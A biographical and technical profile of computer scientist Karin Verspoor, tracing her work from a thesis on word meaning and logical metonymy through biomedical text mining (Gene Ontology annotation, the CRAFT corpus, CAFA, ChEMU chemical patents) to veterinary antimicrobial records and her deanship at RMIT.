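# Karin Verspoor: from computational linguistics to dean of computing at RMIT

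## What did Verspoor study, and what did her doctoral thesis argue?

Karin Verspoor is a computer scientist who works on software for reading biomedical text. She has been dean of the School of Computing Technologies at RMIT University in Melbourne since February 2021. She trained in computational linguistics, which uses computer models to study human language. The related field of natural language processing (NLP) builds software that analyses or produces human language. Her doctorate was in lexical semantics, the study of what words mean and how those meanings combine in sentences. Most of her later research is in text mining, which uses software to find facts, and links between them, in large collections of text. Her early publications are under the name Cornelia Maria Verspoor.

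The table of her posts is based mainly on two profiles, RMIT University's *Karin Verspoor* and her author page at The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public. Profiles like these come from the person or the employer, and neither gives dates for her years in the United States. "About" marks a date calculated from the lengths of time listed on The Conversation page.

| Years | Post | Place |
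| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997–1998 | Research fellow | Microsoft Research Institute, Macquarie University, Sydney |
| about 1998–2003 | Work at two start-ups | Intelligenesis/Webmind, New York; Applied Semantics, Los Angeles |
| about 2003–2008 | Researcher | Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico |
| about 2008–2011 | Research assistant professor | University of Colorado School of Medicine |
| December 2011 to about 2014 | Principal researcher, later scientific director for health and life sciences | NICTA (National ICT Australia), Melbourne |
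| March 2014 – December 2016 | Associate professor | University of Melbourne |
| January 2017 – March 2021 | Professor | University of Melbourne |
| February 2021 – present | Dean, School of Computing Technologies | RMIT University, Melbourne |

### Rice and Edinburgh

Verspoor completed a double major in computer science and cognitive science at Rice University in Houston in 1993. Interviewed for *Text mining gold* in Science Meets Business, she recalled being drawn to the question of "how to get computers to think and understand language". The Rice course suited her because it combined computing with psychology, philosophy and linguistics.

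She then moved to the University of Edinburgh, where both of her theses dealt with verbs. The first was her 1994 master's thesis, *A Cognitively Relevant Lexical Semantics*. Verspoor writes in *Some information about my theses* that she aimed to capture, in a working computer grammar, the regularities of syntax that are based on what verbs mean. Her example is the dative alternation, which lets English speakers say either *John gave a book to Mary* or *John gave Mary a book*. Only some verbs allow both forms, and a grammar with no information about verb meaning has to list them one at a time.

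Verspoor completed her doctorate at Edinburgh's Centre for Cognitive Science in August 1997. Her primary supervisor was Alex Lascarides, and her second was Claire Grover. Lascarides's theory of how sentences in a discourse connect became one of the thesis's main tools.

### Word meaning and context

In *Contextually-Dependent Lexical Semantics* (1997), Verspoor argues that interpretation starts from the lexicon, the store of information about individual words that a speaker or a program draws on, but that a word's final meaning depends on the sentence and the conversation around it. She therefore has to model syntax (how words are arranged), semantics (the meaning that stays constant across contexts) and pragmatics (how context and general knowledge affect understanding) together.

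Her opening example is *John drinks*. Drinking involves a drinker and something drunk, but the sentence mentions only the drinker. A theory that pairs every piece of syntax with exactly one piece of meaning cannot cover both *John drinks* and *John drinks milk* while keeping the verb's meaning constant. Unless the context suggests otherwise, English speakers may also well take *John drinks* to mean that John drinks alcohol, although no word in the sentence refers to alcohol.

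Verspoor argues that general reasoning can't handle the whole problem, because some facts about usage belong to a language and have no counterpart in the world. Hobbs and colleagues had proposed something close to a pure reasoning approach in 1993, with a single process of inference that drew on both grammar and world knowledge. But English speakers meet *on* Tuesday, *in* March and *in* the morning, and knowing about calendars doesn't predict the preposition, since all three are stretches of time. English speakers also use an animal's name for its meat, and they easily extend this to new cases such as kangaroo or even aardvark. Yet *We ate cow for dinner* sounds wrong, because the English lexicon already contains *beef*.

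Verspoor separates linguistic knowledge from world knowledge and asks how they interact. Her word entries follow Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, a theory in which most grammatical information is stored in the entries for words. The entries are arranged in a hierarchy, so a fact common to many verbs needs to be stated only once. Grammar and lexicon together produce a logical form, a formal statement of the sentence's meaning, and pragmatic reasoning works on that result without drawing on the lexicon again.

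She tests the scheme on three types of sentences. The first type contains prepositional phrases. In *John baked a cake for Mary*, Mary is meant to benefit from the cake, while in *John jogged a mile for Mary* she benefits from the whole event. The second type includes sentences such as *John hammered the metal flat*, where the hammering flattens the metal, although the verb alone doesn't imply that result. Some of these sentences make sense only in the right context. Hammering metal "safe" is puzzling until one learns that the metal is a dangerous edge sticking out of a slide. For the third type, logical metonymy, she uses counts from real text.

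### How to begin a book

In logical metonymy, a speaker mentions a thing and the listener supplies an event. *John began the book* usually means that he began reading or writing it. The listener has to infer this because "begin" takes an event as its object, and a book is not an event. The inferred event depends on the noun. People begin a sandwich by eating or making it, and a beer by drinking or brewing it.

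A dictionary that listed every sense of *begin* separately (begin-reading, begin-eating, begin-smoking) would never be complete, and it would not prevent a program from concluding that John had begun smoking the book. World knowledge alone cannot determine the meaning either. People sit in chairs and drive through tunnels, but *John began a chair* cannot mean that he sat down, and *John began the tunnel* cannot mean that he drove into it.

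The linguist James Pustejovsky had offered a more promising account, in which the noun's own lexical entry contains the missing event. Two of the four slots in his "qualia structure" matter here. The agentive slot holds the event that brings the thing into existence, which for a book is writing. The telic slot holds what the thing is for, which for a book is reading. When "begin" is combined with a noun that denotes an object, the interpreter takes an event from one of these slots.

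Verspoor accepts the mechanism but thinks it allows far too many readings. If every noun came with both slots filled, *John began the film* could mean that he began watching it, and *John began the nails* that he began hammering them in, readings she marks as impossible. Other linguists had tried to exclude such readings with general restrictions, but she finds counterexamples to these. Danièle Godard and Jacques Jayez had required the hidden event to modify the object in some way. Reading does not modify a book, and she finds their reply, that a reader adds an "informational layer" to it, "somewhat forced". Pustejovsky and Pierrette Bouillon had required an event with a built-in end point, which would exclude the acceptable sentence *John began the violin when he was five*.

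She therefore turned to the British National Corpus, a collection of over 100 million words, about 90% of it written and the rest transcribed speech. Software picked out sentences in which a noun phrase followed "begin" or "finish". Verspoor then discarded by hand cases such as *begin the inspection*, where the noun already denotes an event, and read the others in context to decide what each writer or speaker had meant.

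The construction was rare. Of 40,407 sentences with "begin" as a verb, 4,470 had a noun phrase following it, and only 164 of those were logical metonymies, or 0.41% of the total. "Finish" had a higher yield, with 319 metonymies in the 940 sentences she examined out of 2,799 candidates. She repeated the procedure with "begin on" for comparison. The counts below show where the missing event came from.

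| Source of the missing event | begin | finish | begin on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making the thing (agentive) | 65 (39.6%) | 94 (29.5%) | 4 (16%) |
| Using the thing (telic) | 91 (55.4%) | 211 (66.1%) | 5 (20%) |
| Context alone | 8 (4.9%) | 14 (4.4%) | 16 (64%) |
| All metonymies | 164 | 319 | 25 |

About 95% of the readings of "begin" and "finish" match an event that the noun's lexical entry could supply. "Begin on" behaves quite differently, although 25 examples are too few for reliable percentages. In one of them, *she began on me* meant that she began undressing the speaker, which nobody could work out from the pronoun.

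The readings based on use covered only about twenty categories of noun. People began or finished meals, drinks, stories, songs, prison sentences, courses of medicine and a few other things, but a corpus of that size mentions far more kinds of object. Verspoor concludes that these readings depend on convention. Readings about making something are available for manufactured things in general, given some help from context. A reading about use is available only where English speakers conventionally use the noun in that way, and only then should the lexicon store the event. So *began the sandwich* can mean began eating it, *began the beer* began drinking it, *began the cigarette* began smoking it and *began the song* began singing it, but *began the dictionary* can't mean began consulting it, and *began the door* can't mean began opening it. Although people eat apples just as they eat sandwiches,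 she finds *began the apple* doubtful, along with *began the orange juice* and *began the pipe*.

The counts support Verspoor's general claim better than her individual examples. The corpus had no cases of "begin" with a drink meaning to start drinking it, or with a cigarette meaning to start smoking it, although she presents both as highly conventional. "Finish" did have those readings, 55 times for drinks and five for cigarettes, which supports her examples if, as she maintains, the convention belongs to the noun and holds for every verb of this kind. Even the stock example is scarce, as "begin" with something written meant writing it in 34 cases and reading it in two and a half (she counted one unclear passage as half). Verspoor concedes that a corpus cannot show which sentences are impossible, so she relies on judgements of acceptability for those, and some readers will find *began the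 film* passable.

A second worry is that the argument is circular. If the only reason to posit a stored use for "book" and none for "nail" is that one sentence sounds right and the other sounds wrong, the stored use does not explain the difference. She answers that the same difference appears elsewhere. *A fast book* can be one that is fast to read, but *a fast nail* cannot be one that is fast to hammer in. This is a reasonable reply, but it does not explain why some uses became conventional and others did not, and she says she does not know.

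Context enters at the last step. Lascarides and Ann Copestake had shown that a goat who "enjoyed" a book can be understood to have eaten it, because the story overrides the usual assumption of reading. Verspoor noticed that "begin" resists this. After hearing that a goat ate everything in its cage, a listener can make sense of *He began on your book*, but *He began your book* does not fit. She traces the difference to the entries of the verbs:

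- With "enjoy", the noun's conventional event passes into the logical form as a default, and discourse can replace it.
- With "begin", the event passes in as a fixed part of the meaning. The goat has to have begun reading, no sensible link to the previous sentence exists, and the discourse breaks down.
- With "begin on", the logical form records only that someone began doing something to the book, and context fills in the rest.

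A theory based only on world knowledge would give *begin the book* and *begin on the book* the same meaning, and it could not explain why only one of them sounds natural with the goat as its subject.

### What a computer's lexicon should hold

In her advice to builders of NLP systems, Verspoor concedes that many systems can manage without any of this. Statistical programs were already labelling words as nouns or verbs with 96–97% accuracy, using no information about meaning. Programs that interpret or compose text do need it. Most systems of the time gave each word a fixed list of senses and tried to pick the right one, but she considers any such list inadequate because people keep extending the language. For example, a program that defines "cloud" only as a mass of water vapour will wrongly infer from *a cloud of mosquitoes* that somebody got wet.

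She argues for lexical entries that leave part of the meaning open and include defaults, rules for extending senses, and the frequency of each sense. Linguistic theory should determine what an entry can contain, and a corpus should supply the conventions. For logical metonymy, she sets out a procedure in which a program first finds the most common verb of creation used with each noun (*bake* for a cake) and the most common other verb (*read* for a book). It then searches the corpus for metonymies and stores the non-creation verb only for nouns that appear in a metonymy based on the object's use.

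She acknowledged two problems with the plan. A person would have to decide whether each metonymy was about making or using, because that decision required the understanding the lexicon was meant to provide. The program would also treat a missing example as a forbidden one, which was risky for a construction this uncommon. In addition, the plan called for a corpus with full grammatical analysis and semantic labels on its nouns and verbs, and no such corpus was available. She was firm that statistics alone could never detect subtle differences of meaning. She made that judgement in 1997, long before large language models (AI models trained on very large amounts of text to generate language) began to pick up such differences without a hand-designed lexicon.

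### A year at Macquarie

Verspoor then spent a year at the Microsoft Research Institute at Macquarie University working on the reverse problem, generating text from stored representations of meaning. This was part of the Dynamic Document Delivery project, whose POWER system generated descriptions of museum objects from a database. The group wanted those descriptions in more than one language.

Names were a problem when one of the languages was Chinese. A word like "black" has a translation, but the name of a maker or a town generally has no meaning to translate, and a Chinese text cannot just keep the Roman letters. Wan and Verspoor (1998) set out a five-stage method for country and place names in *Automatic English-Chinese name transliteration for development of multilingual resources*, published at a computational linguistics conference in Montreal that August. The program looks for an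 existing translation in a dictionary, splits whatever remains into syllables, and divides these into pieces that a Mandarin speaker can pronounce. It then matches each piece to Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Roman letters, and finally to a Chinese character.

"Faeroe Islands" illustrates the stages. "Faeroe" is not in the dictionary, so the program splits it into "fae" and "roe". Mandarin has no vowel that matches the one in "fae", so that piece becomes *fei*, the nearest available syllable. "Roe" becomes *luo*. "Islands" has a translation, *qun dao*, which the program puts at the end. The result, *fei luo qun dao*, matches a standard Chinese name for the islands.

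That is the only worked example, and Wan and Verspoor give no accuracy figure for their method. They call it "far from robust" because a mistake in an early stage carries through to later ones, long names come out harder to recognise than short ones, and a name whose spelling has not adapted to English will probably come out wrong. They were already looking into replacing their hand-written pronunciation rules with a program that would learn the correspondences from a corpus of names.

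## How did she move from start-ups to biomedical text mining?

### Webmind

After Macquarie, Verspoor left academic research for Intelligenesis, a New York company that the mathematician Ben Goertzel and some friends had founded in 1997 to build a general artificial intelligence. She directed natural language engineering at the company, which later took the name of its program, Webmind. She later told Science Meets Business that the plan was for a thinking machine to predict the stock market, and that "it was crazy and so much fun".

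That June, Sherwood (2000) interviewed her for *Artificial IQ*, an article in a New Jersey newspaper. The team wanted Webmind to think abstractly, relationally and creatively, as people do, but its first uses would be searching for information and forecasting numbers such as share prices. The forecasts would take account of past events and psychological factors as well as a numerical model. A week before the interview appeared, the company had signed its first commercial partner, NetCurrents, which monitored what people wrote about its clients online.

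Verspoor wanted to give the program tools for learning rather than fill it with facts. She said that AI researchers had traditionally told machines facts, such as that a cup is distinct from a glass. But it is hard to identify all the important relationships, and encoding them by hand takes a lot of work. "Eventually you hit a dead end," she said, unless the system can learn for itself. She wanted it to learn like a child who hears the word "cup" while someone points at a green one, and who later grasps that a cup doesn't have to be green. In her thesis, she had similarly criticized dictionaries that try to list every sense of a word.

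She also thought little of the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. She objected that a machine could pass by simulating conversation, without learning anything. That is a fair criticism of a short test with predictable questions, but it is weaker if the questioner is patient and could teach the machine a new word, then ask it to use the word ten minutes later.

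In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) also considered the test useless as a guide for building AI. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, which for Webmind was the Internet. His design had separate modules for reasoning, learning and language, all working on one shared network of concepts, and he expected general intelligence to emerge from their interaction. At its peak the project employed 50 scientists and engineers on four continents, and Goertzel reports raising roughly $21 million from private investors.

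The company failed in late March 2001, during the slump in technology shares. The next month, Goertzel wrote that his team had written much of the code but needed new funding and another 18 to 24 months to complete a first version. He hoped for a moderately intelligent conversation with "Baby Webmind" in 2002. The company closed before anyone could find out whether learning would take Webmind past the dead end that Verspoor described.

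### Applied Semantics

Verspoor's other start-up, Applied Semantics in Los Angeles, had a narrower aim and did much better. Its software worked out what a web page was about, and its AdSense product used this to choose relevant advertisements. Google bought the company in 2003, according to *Adam Weissman*, the Mind & Life Institute's profile of the company's co-founder. Google kept the AdSense name for its own service that places advertisements on other people's websites. Verspoor told Science Meets Business that she missed research despite the company's success, and she took a post at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

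### Los Alamos and the Gene Ontology

Verspoor's papers are consistent with the estimate that she was at Los Alamos from about 2003 to 2008, but they don't show exactly when she arrived or left. *Protein Annotation as Term Categorization in the Gene Ontology* (Verspoor, Cohn and colleagues, 2004), from a workshop in March that year, lists the laboratory as their address, and she still used that address on a paper published in 2006. By 2009 she was publishing with researchers from Colorado.

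She described Los Alamos to Science Meets Business as "the home of the human genome project", which overstates its part. The project was an international effort with many centres, funded in the United States by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. Los Alamos, a Department of Energy laboratory, was one of the participants. Its scientists mapped chromosome 16, and GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, grew out of a collection begun there, so a computational linguist at the laboratory could find biologists with more data than they could handle.

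Much of her work there concerned the Gene Ontology, a standard hierarchy of terms for describing what genes and proteins do. It has three branches, and *The TREC 2004 genomics track categorization task* gives an example of each:

- Molecular function covers what a protein does chemically, such as binding to another protein.
- Biological process covers the larger activity it contributes to, such as cell differentiation.
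- Cellular component covers where in the cell it works, such as the nucleus.

Narrow terms sit below broad ones within a branch. "DNA ligation" is a child of "DNA repair", so a protein that carries out DNA ligation also counts as carrying out DNA repair. Curators, who usually have doctorates, read papers and assign the terms by hand.

Verspoor's group first tried to do this from text in a public competition called BioCreAtIvE. *Protein annotation as term categorization in the gene ontology using word proximity* (Verspoor, Cohn and colleagues, 2005) describes two tasks. In one, the program received a protein, an article and a Gene Ontology term, and had to find the passage that justified the match. The group's best entry started with the few words in the term's label and added others that tended to occur in the same paragraphs. It then picked the paragraph containing the most words from the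 enlarged list. Professional annotators judged the result good for 38% of the 1,076 queries and perfect for 24%, although the program ignored the protein's name.

The other task was harder, because the program had to choose the term itself. Only 16% of its choices were even close to the right term in the hierarchy, counting grandparents, cousins and other near relations as close.

### From a protein's sequence to its function

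For their next method, the group kept the software that searched the hierarchy but gave it a different kind of evidence. Verspoor, Cohn and colleagues, in *A Categorization Approach to Automated Ontological Function Annotation*, published in 2006, started from the protein's sequence of amino acids. Proteins with similar sequences often do similar jobs, so a biologist with an unknown protein would usually look up its closest known relative and copy that protein's terms. The new method drew on a whole neighbourhood of relatives:

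1. A standard search program, PSI-BLAST, compares the unknown protein with a large public database and lists the similar ones. Each match has an e-value, the number of equally good matches to be expected by chance, so a low value means a close match. The group accepted values up to 10, which lets in very distant relatives.
2. The software collects the Gene Ontology terms already attached to those relatives in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. A term counts once for every relative that has it, and close relatives count for more. The weight is *e* raised to the power of minus the e-value, so a match with an e-value of 0.01 has a weight of 0.99 and one with an e-value of 3 has a weight of 0.05.
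3. A program called POSOC places the weighted terms in the hierarchy and passes their weight up to the broader terms above them. It scores the terms and returns a ranked list of those that best represent the whole collection.

The ranking has to avoid being too general or too detailed. The term at the top of a branch covers everything below it but is too general to be useful to a biologist. Returning every term in the collection keeps all the detail but doesn't summarise anything. POSOC has a "specificity" setting to control this balance. A value near 1 produces a few general terms, and a value above 4 produces many narrow ones.

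Scoring the answers required some new mathematics. The usual measures are precision, the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. Suppose curators have given a protein five terms, and a program predicts four, three of which are on the curators' list. Its precision is 3/4, or 75%, and its recall is 3/5, or 60%. The F-score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 67% in this example.

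These measures treat a near miss as a complete failure. A program that assigns "DNA repair" when the curators chose "DNA ligation" gets no credit, even though its answer is also true. When the group copied the terms of the closest relative and accepted only exact matches, precision was 39% and recall 28% for molecular function, and 20% and 14% for biological process.

Verspoor and colleagues compared each predicted term and all the terms above it in the hierarchy with the correct term and all the terms above that. Hierarchical precision is the number of terms the two sets share divided by the size of the predicted set, and hierarchical recall is the same number divided by the size of the correct set. In their example, the predicted set has five terms, the correct set has three, and they share two, so hierarchical precision is 2/5 and hierarchical recall is 2/3. Exact matching would score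 both as zero. If a protein has several terms, the program calculates precision by comparing each predicted term with its best match among the correct ones and averaging the results. For recall, it compares each correct term with its best match among the predictions and averages those results.

They tested the method on 1,282 proteins with known functions, removing each protein from its own search results. They also excluded terms that other software had assigned, since many of those came from sequence similarity and including them would have meant checking one automatic guess against another.

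With specificity set to 2, POSOC had higher hierarchical precision than simple copying. The improvement was largest when it used the full neighbourhood of relatives. Hierarchical recall fell somewhat, and the combined F-score hardly changed. The group argued that biologists would accept this trade-off, because they would rather have a few reliable terms than a longer list with more mistakes.

That may well be right, but the scoring also favours the method. An answer that is correct but too general gets full marks for hierarchical precision, and a low specificity setting produces general answers. Verspoor and colleagues acknowledged that this explained part of the result, and left measuring how general the predictions and correct answers were to future work. They also pointed out that a program couldn't score well overall just by naming the top term of each branch, because its recall would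 be very low.

### Colorado and the trouble with abstracts

Verspoor moved to the University of Colorado School of Medicine in about 2008 and stayed until December 2011. She told Science Meets Business that the chance to work exclusively on biomedical text mining attracted her.

Most researchers in the field had built and tested their tools on abstracts, the short summaries at the start of scientific papers. But whole articles were becoming easy to obtain, and by 2009 the free archive PubMed Central held 1.3 million of them. Articles contain features that abstracts mostly lack, such as section headings, figure captions, citations, formulas and long asides in parentheses. Verspoor, with Cohen, Johnson and other colleagues, compared the two kinds of text in *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text* (2010). They found that tools trained to recognise gene names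 in abstracts did far worse on the bodies of articles.

To measure and fix such problems, researchers needed a corpus of whole articles that people had annotated with the right answers. The Colorado group built one, the Colorado Richly Annotated Full Text corpus (CRAFT). *A corpus of full-text journal articles is a robust evaluation tool* (Verspoor, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) describes it and reports how existing tools performed on it. Lawrence Hunter supervised the project, a team of linguists did the grammatical annotation, and Verspoor planned and directed the experiments on the tools. The paper came out in August 2012, after she had left for Melbourne.

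CRAFT contains 97 articles, with 30,800 sentences and 793,627 tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks). The group chose articles that curators of the mouse genome had used as evidence for Gene Ontology terms. Software first divided the text into sentences and tokens, labelled parts of speech and drew a tree of each sentence's grammar. Annotators then corrected all of it by hand, which took about 80 hours of work a week for two and a half years. *Concept annotation in the CRAFT corpus* (Bada, Eckert and colleagues, 2012) describes a further layer, which marks mentions of genes, cell types, chemicals, species and other concepts from nine standard vocabularies.

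The annotators agreed on about 90% of the grammatical structure. The software's first attempt had 67% recall and only 34% precision when scored against the finished trees, so the hand correction was necessary.

### How the tools did on whole articles

The group released 67 of the articles and used them to compare five kinds of tool. Sentence splitting was the easiest task, and one toolkit, LingPipe, reached an F-score of 98%. Two others reached only 80%, mainly because they could not separate section headings from the surrounding text. Tokenizers, which divide sentences into words and symbols, scored between 88% and 95%.

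No part-of-speech tagger reached 80%, even though taggers for general English had been scoring 96–97% when Verspoor wrote her thesis. Some of the gap arose because taggers used different sets of labels. Excluding mismatched labels raised the best score to 87%, which still left many errors that would be passed on to the next program.

The remaining tools were parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence, and programs that recognise gene names. The group tested them as supplied, retrained several on 60 of the articles, and tested them again on the other seven. The table gives F-scores for every tool except ClearParser, whose score is the share of words it correctly linked to the words they depend on. For gene names, any overlap with the annotators' answer counted as a match.

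| Tool | Task | As supplied | Retrained on CRAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley parser | Grouping words into phrases | 63% | 84% |
| Bikel parser | Grouping words into phrases | 65% | 81% |
| Stanford parser | Grouping words into phrases | 63% | 76% |
| ClearParser | Linking words to each other | 70% | 88% |
| LingPipe | Recognising gene names | 46% | 64% |
| ABNER | Recognising gene names | 58% | 51% |

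Retraining helped every parser in the table by a wide margin, but the gene-name results were mixed. As supplied, LingPipe found 86% of the gene names (its recall), but only 32% of its answers were right (its precision). After retraining, it found 67%, and 62% of its answers were right. ABNER's precision also rose, from 50% to 72%, but its recall dropped from 69% to 40%. Verspoor and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to how they had set up the training. BANNER, which they did not retrain, scored 61% as supplied, close to the best retrained program.

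On the seven test articles, parsers trained on biomedical text mostly did no better than those trained on general English. The Charniak-Johnson parser scored 64% with its general model and 58% with its biomedical one.

The difference between abstracts and articles does not explain all of these low scores. Every corpus has its own conventions for marking up grammar and names, and a retrained tool learns those conventions along with the language. Verspoor and colleagues replied that the 2010 comparison had used identical guidelines for abstracts and article bodies, and performance had still differed. This shows that the type of text matters, but not how much of the improvement in the table it accounts for. The parsing scores are also somewhat higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the group gave most parsers hand-corrected tokens and parts of speech instead of a tagger's output,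 which contains mistakes.

### A large test of protein function prediction

While at Colorado, Verspoor also took part in the first Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA), a large competition to predict what proteins do. *A large-scale evaluation of computational protein function prediction* (Radivojac, Clark and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, and she was one of its roughly one hundred authors. Predrag Radivojac and Iddo Friedberg conceived and supervised the experiment, and Verspoor was among the many participants who supplied predictions and descriptions of their methods. Bio-IT World's *Computational Challenges of Protein Function Prediction* (2013) puts the total at 102 researchers and students.

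The organisers avoided the circularity that had worried the Los Alamos group by collecting predictions before the experimental results were available. In September 2010 they released 48,298 proteins whose functions no one had confirmed by experiment, and gave the teams four months to predict Gene Ontology terms for them. They then waited 11 months for new laboratory findings to reach the databases. By that time 866 of the proteins had experimentally supported terms, and the organisers scored 54 methods on those.

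Copying terms from similar proteins, which Verspoor had tried to improve on in 2006, achieved a best F-score of 38% for molecular function and 26% for biological process. The leading methods did considerably better, and Radivojac and colleagues judged them good enough to guide experiments. But the results for biological process fell below their expectations, partly because related proteins can play different roles in different tissues and organisms. The best methods in the second round beat those from the first, according to *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement*, and *On the state of protein function prediction* reports clear further gains by the fourth round in all three branches of the Gene Ontology.

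## What did she do at NICTA, Melbourne and RMIT?

In December 2011, Verspoor moved from Colorado to the Melbourne laboratory of NICTA, a publicly funded company founded in 2002 to do information and communications technology research that could benefit the Australian economy. According to The Conversation, she was a principal researcher there, led a team in biomedical informatics (computing applied to biological and medical data) and was scientific director for health and life sciences. She became an associate professor at the University of Melbourne in March 2014. The next year NICTA, which had lost its funding, merged with the national science agency, CSIRO, to form a unit called Data61.

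The University of Melbourne made her a professor in January 2017. She was also deputy head of its School of Computing and Information Systems, director of health technologies in the engineering school, and deputy director of the Centre for Digital Transformation of Health. The university's *Prof Karin Verspoor* still lists her as an honorary professorial fellow.

She also took on several other posts in these years and kept them after she left. Since August 2016 she has been a director of BioGrid Australia, which links health data from different institutions for research. She co-founded the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and leads its Victorian branch. She is also deputy director of a training centre in cognitive computing for medical technologies, for which Melbourne lists Australian Research Council grants from 2018.

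### Reading reactions in chemical patents

Verspoor expanded her text mining from biology into chemistry. Companies often disclose a new compound in a patent up to three years before it appears in a journal, and some methods of making compounds appear only in patents. The publisher Elsevier's database of reactions, Reaxys, depends on people selecting the information by hand. Researchers at Melbourne and Elsevier set up a public competition, ChEMU (Cheminformatics Elsevier Melbourne University), to find out how much of this work software could do. *ChEMU 2020* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first round. Verspoor was the last of its 15 authors and the corresponding author.

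As with the CRAFT corpus, the organisers began by annotating text. They took 1,500 passages, averaging 168 words, from 180 English-language patents. Software marked the places where the text seemed to match details already in Reaxys. Two chemists then independently corrected and completed the marks, and a third settled their disagreements.

He and colleagues report annotator agreement of 98% for names and quantities and 95% for reaction steps. These figures compare one chemist's annotations with the third chemist's final version. Agreement between the two chemists who worked independently was 95% and 90%, respectively, which is a better measure of how difficult the task was.

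A program had to find three kinds of information:

- Entities are the chemicals, times, temperatures, yields and example numbers. Each chemical also needs a role, such as starting material, solvent or reaction product.
- Trigger words show that a step is taking place. A "reaction step" helps to convert the starting materials into the product, and a "work-up" step isolates or purifies it.
- Relations connect a trigger word to its entities. "Arg1" connects it to a chemical, and "ArgM" to a time, temperature or yield.

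One passage in the corpus includes the sentence *The solution was stirred at 80° for 5 h*. It ends with *The title compound of 1.180 g, 95.2% was used without further purification*. Under the annotation rules, the two sentences produce these entries:

| Words in the patent | Label | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stirred | Reaction step | Trigger word |
| 80° | Temperature | ArgM of "stirred" |
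| 5 h | Time | ArgM of "stirred" |
| used | Reaction step | Trigger word |
| title compound | Reaction product | Arg1 of "used" |
| 1.180 g | Yield, other units | ArgM of "used" |
| 95.2% | Yield, per cent | ArgM of "used" |

Times and temperatures are fairly easy to recognise, but a chemical's role depends on what the chemist does with it. Methanol can be a solvent, a starting material or a reagent, and a solvent used only in the work-up counts as "other compound".

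Even the organisers' example is debatable. They label hydrazine monohydrate as a reagent or catalyst, but they define a starting material as a substance that the reaction consumes and that provides atoms to the product. Hydrazine appears to fit that definition, since the product's name contains "hydrazinecarbonyl".

### How well the programs did

The competition had three tracks. In the first, programs found the entities. In the second, they received the correct entities and found the steps. In the third, they did both from plain text. The scores are F-scores that count only exact matches.

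| Track | Organisers' baseline | Best entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entities | 88.9% | 95.7% |
| Steps, with correct entities supplied | 38.2% | 95.4% |
| Both, from plain text | 32.7% | 91.7% |

The baseline for entities was a version of BANNER retrained on the patents. BANNER was one of the gene-name programs that Verspoor's group had tested on CRAFT. The baseline for steps connected trigger words to entities in the same sentence whenever the training data contained that type of pair. It found 89% of the steps, but only 24% of its answers were right.

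An American team, Melaxtech, won all three tracks. It started with BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, and trained it further, first on the competition's patents and then on the labels. The runner-up in the third track relied largely on hand-written rules and scored 80.3%.

Melaxtech's program gave 141 chemicals the wrong role. In 47 of these cases, it confused starting materials with reagents or catalysts. It also missed relations between words that were far apart. In one passage, it did not connect the word "synthesized" near the beginning to the yield several lines later.

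At the competition's workshop, the runner-up team pointed out that the organisers had divided the passages at random, so passages from one patent could end up in both the training and the test data. A program could then do well partly by memorising the wording.

He and colleagues checked the entity scores on the 14 test passages from patents not used in training or development. Melaxtech's score dropped from 95.7% to 87.8%. The researchers describe the methods as robust, but the program's shortfall from a perfect score almost tripled, which would matter to anyone planning to use it on new patents.

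Fourteen passages are too few for a precise estimate, and they may simply have been harder. The rule-based program had less scope for memorising passages, yet its score fell even more, from 89.8% to 76.5%. The winner also still scored about 92% on entities that never appeared in the training material, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of names.

The 2021 round covered anaphora and references from one reaction to another, according to the reference list of *Stress Testing BERT Anaphora Resolution Models for Reaction Extraction in Chemical Patents* (2023). Anaphora is the use of a phrase such as "the mixture" to refer to something mentioned earlier.

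Newer systems divide the work among several large language models. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) describes one with a planner, extraction agents and a checker. The system also includes a version of BioBERT trained on 3,500 annotated abstracts, so human annotation is still useful. Verspoor has kept working on the problem at RMIT, where she supervises two projects from 2024 and 2025 on extracting chemical knowledge.

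### Antibiotics for cats and dogs

While at Melbourne, Verspoor also worked with veterinary researchers on antimicrobials, the group of drugs that includes antibiotics. Careless use encourages resistant bacteria, which pets and people can pass to each other. Clinics record their prescriptions, but often write the reason and the dose in free text that a database can't search.

The records came from a national collection that brings together all seven Australian veterinary schools, as *VetCompass Australia* explains. *Describing the antimicrobial usage patterns of companion animal veterinary practices* (Hur, Hardefeldt and colleagues, 2020) analysed 4.4 million consultations at 137 clinics between 2013 and 2017. Verspoor was the third of five authors. Their program identified drugs using a set of rules and a measure of how similar two words are, which helped it handle variations in spelling.

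Vets gave antimicrobials in 145 of every 1,000 dog consultations and 108 of every 1,000 cat consultations. But cats more often received drugs that an Australian expert group rates as highly important (47 per 1,000 consultations, compared with 38 for dogs), mainly because of cefovecin, a long-acting antibiotic. The rate of antimicrobial use ranged from 57 to 314 per 1,000 consultations across clinics, although some of this variation may reflect the kinds of cases they saw.

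The same five researchers then asked why vets had given the drugs and whether the doses were right, in *Evaluating the dose, indication and agreement with guidelines of antimicrobial use* (Hur, Hardefeldt and colleagues, 2022). They used a language model called VetBERT to assign each record one of 38 reasons, such as a skin disorder or an abscess. They had made VetBERT by taking a model trained on human clinical notes and training it further on 15 million veterinary notes.

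A separate program extracted the dose and divided it by the animal's weight. For example, half a 50 mg tablet twice a day is 50 × 0.5 × 2 = 50 mg a day. For a 10 kg dog, that is 5 mg per kilogram a day, which the researchers could compare with Australian prescribing guidelines.

They checked samples of 100 records by hand. The dose calculation was right in 94% and the reason in 82%. Missing information was a much bigger problem. Of the 453,387 consultations in which an animal received an antimicrobial that acts on the whole body, only 38% had a reason, dose and duration that the software could extract. About 40% had no recorded weight for the animal.

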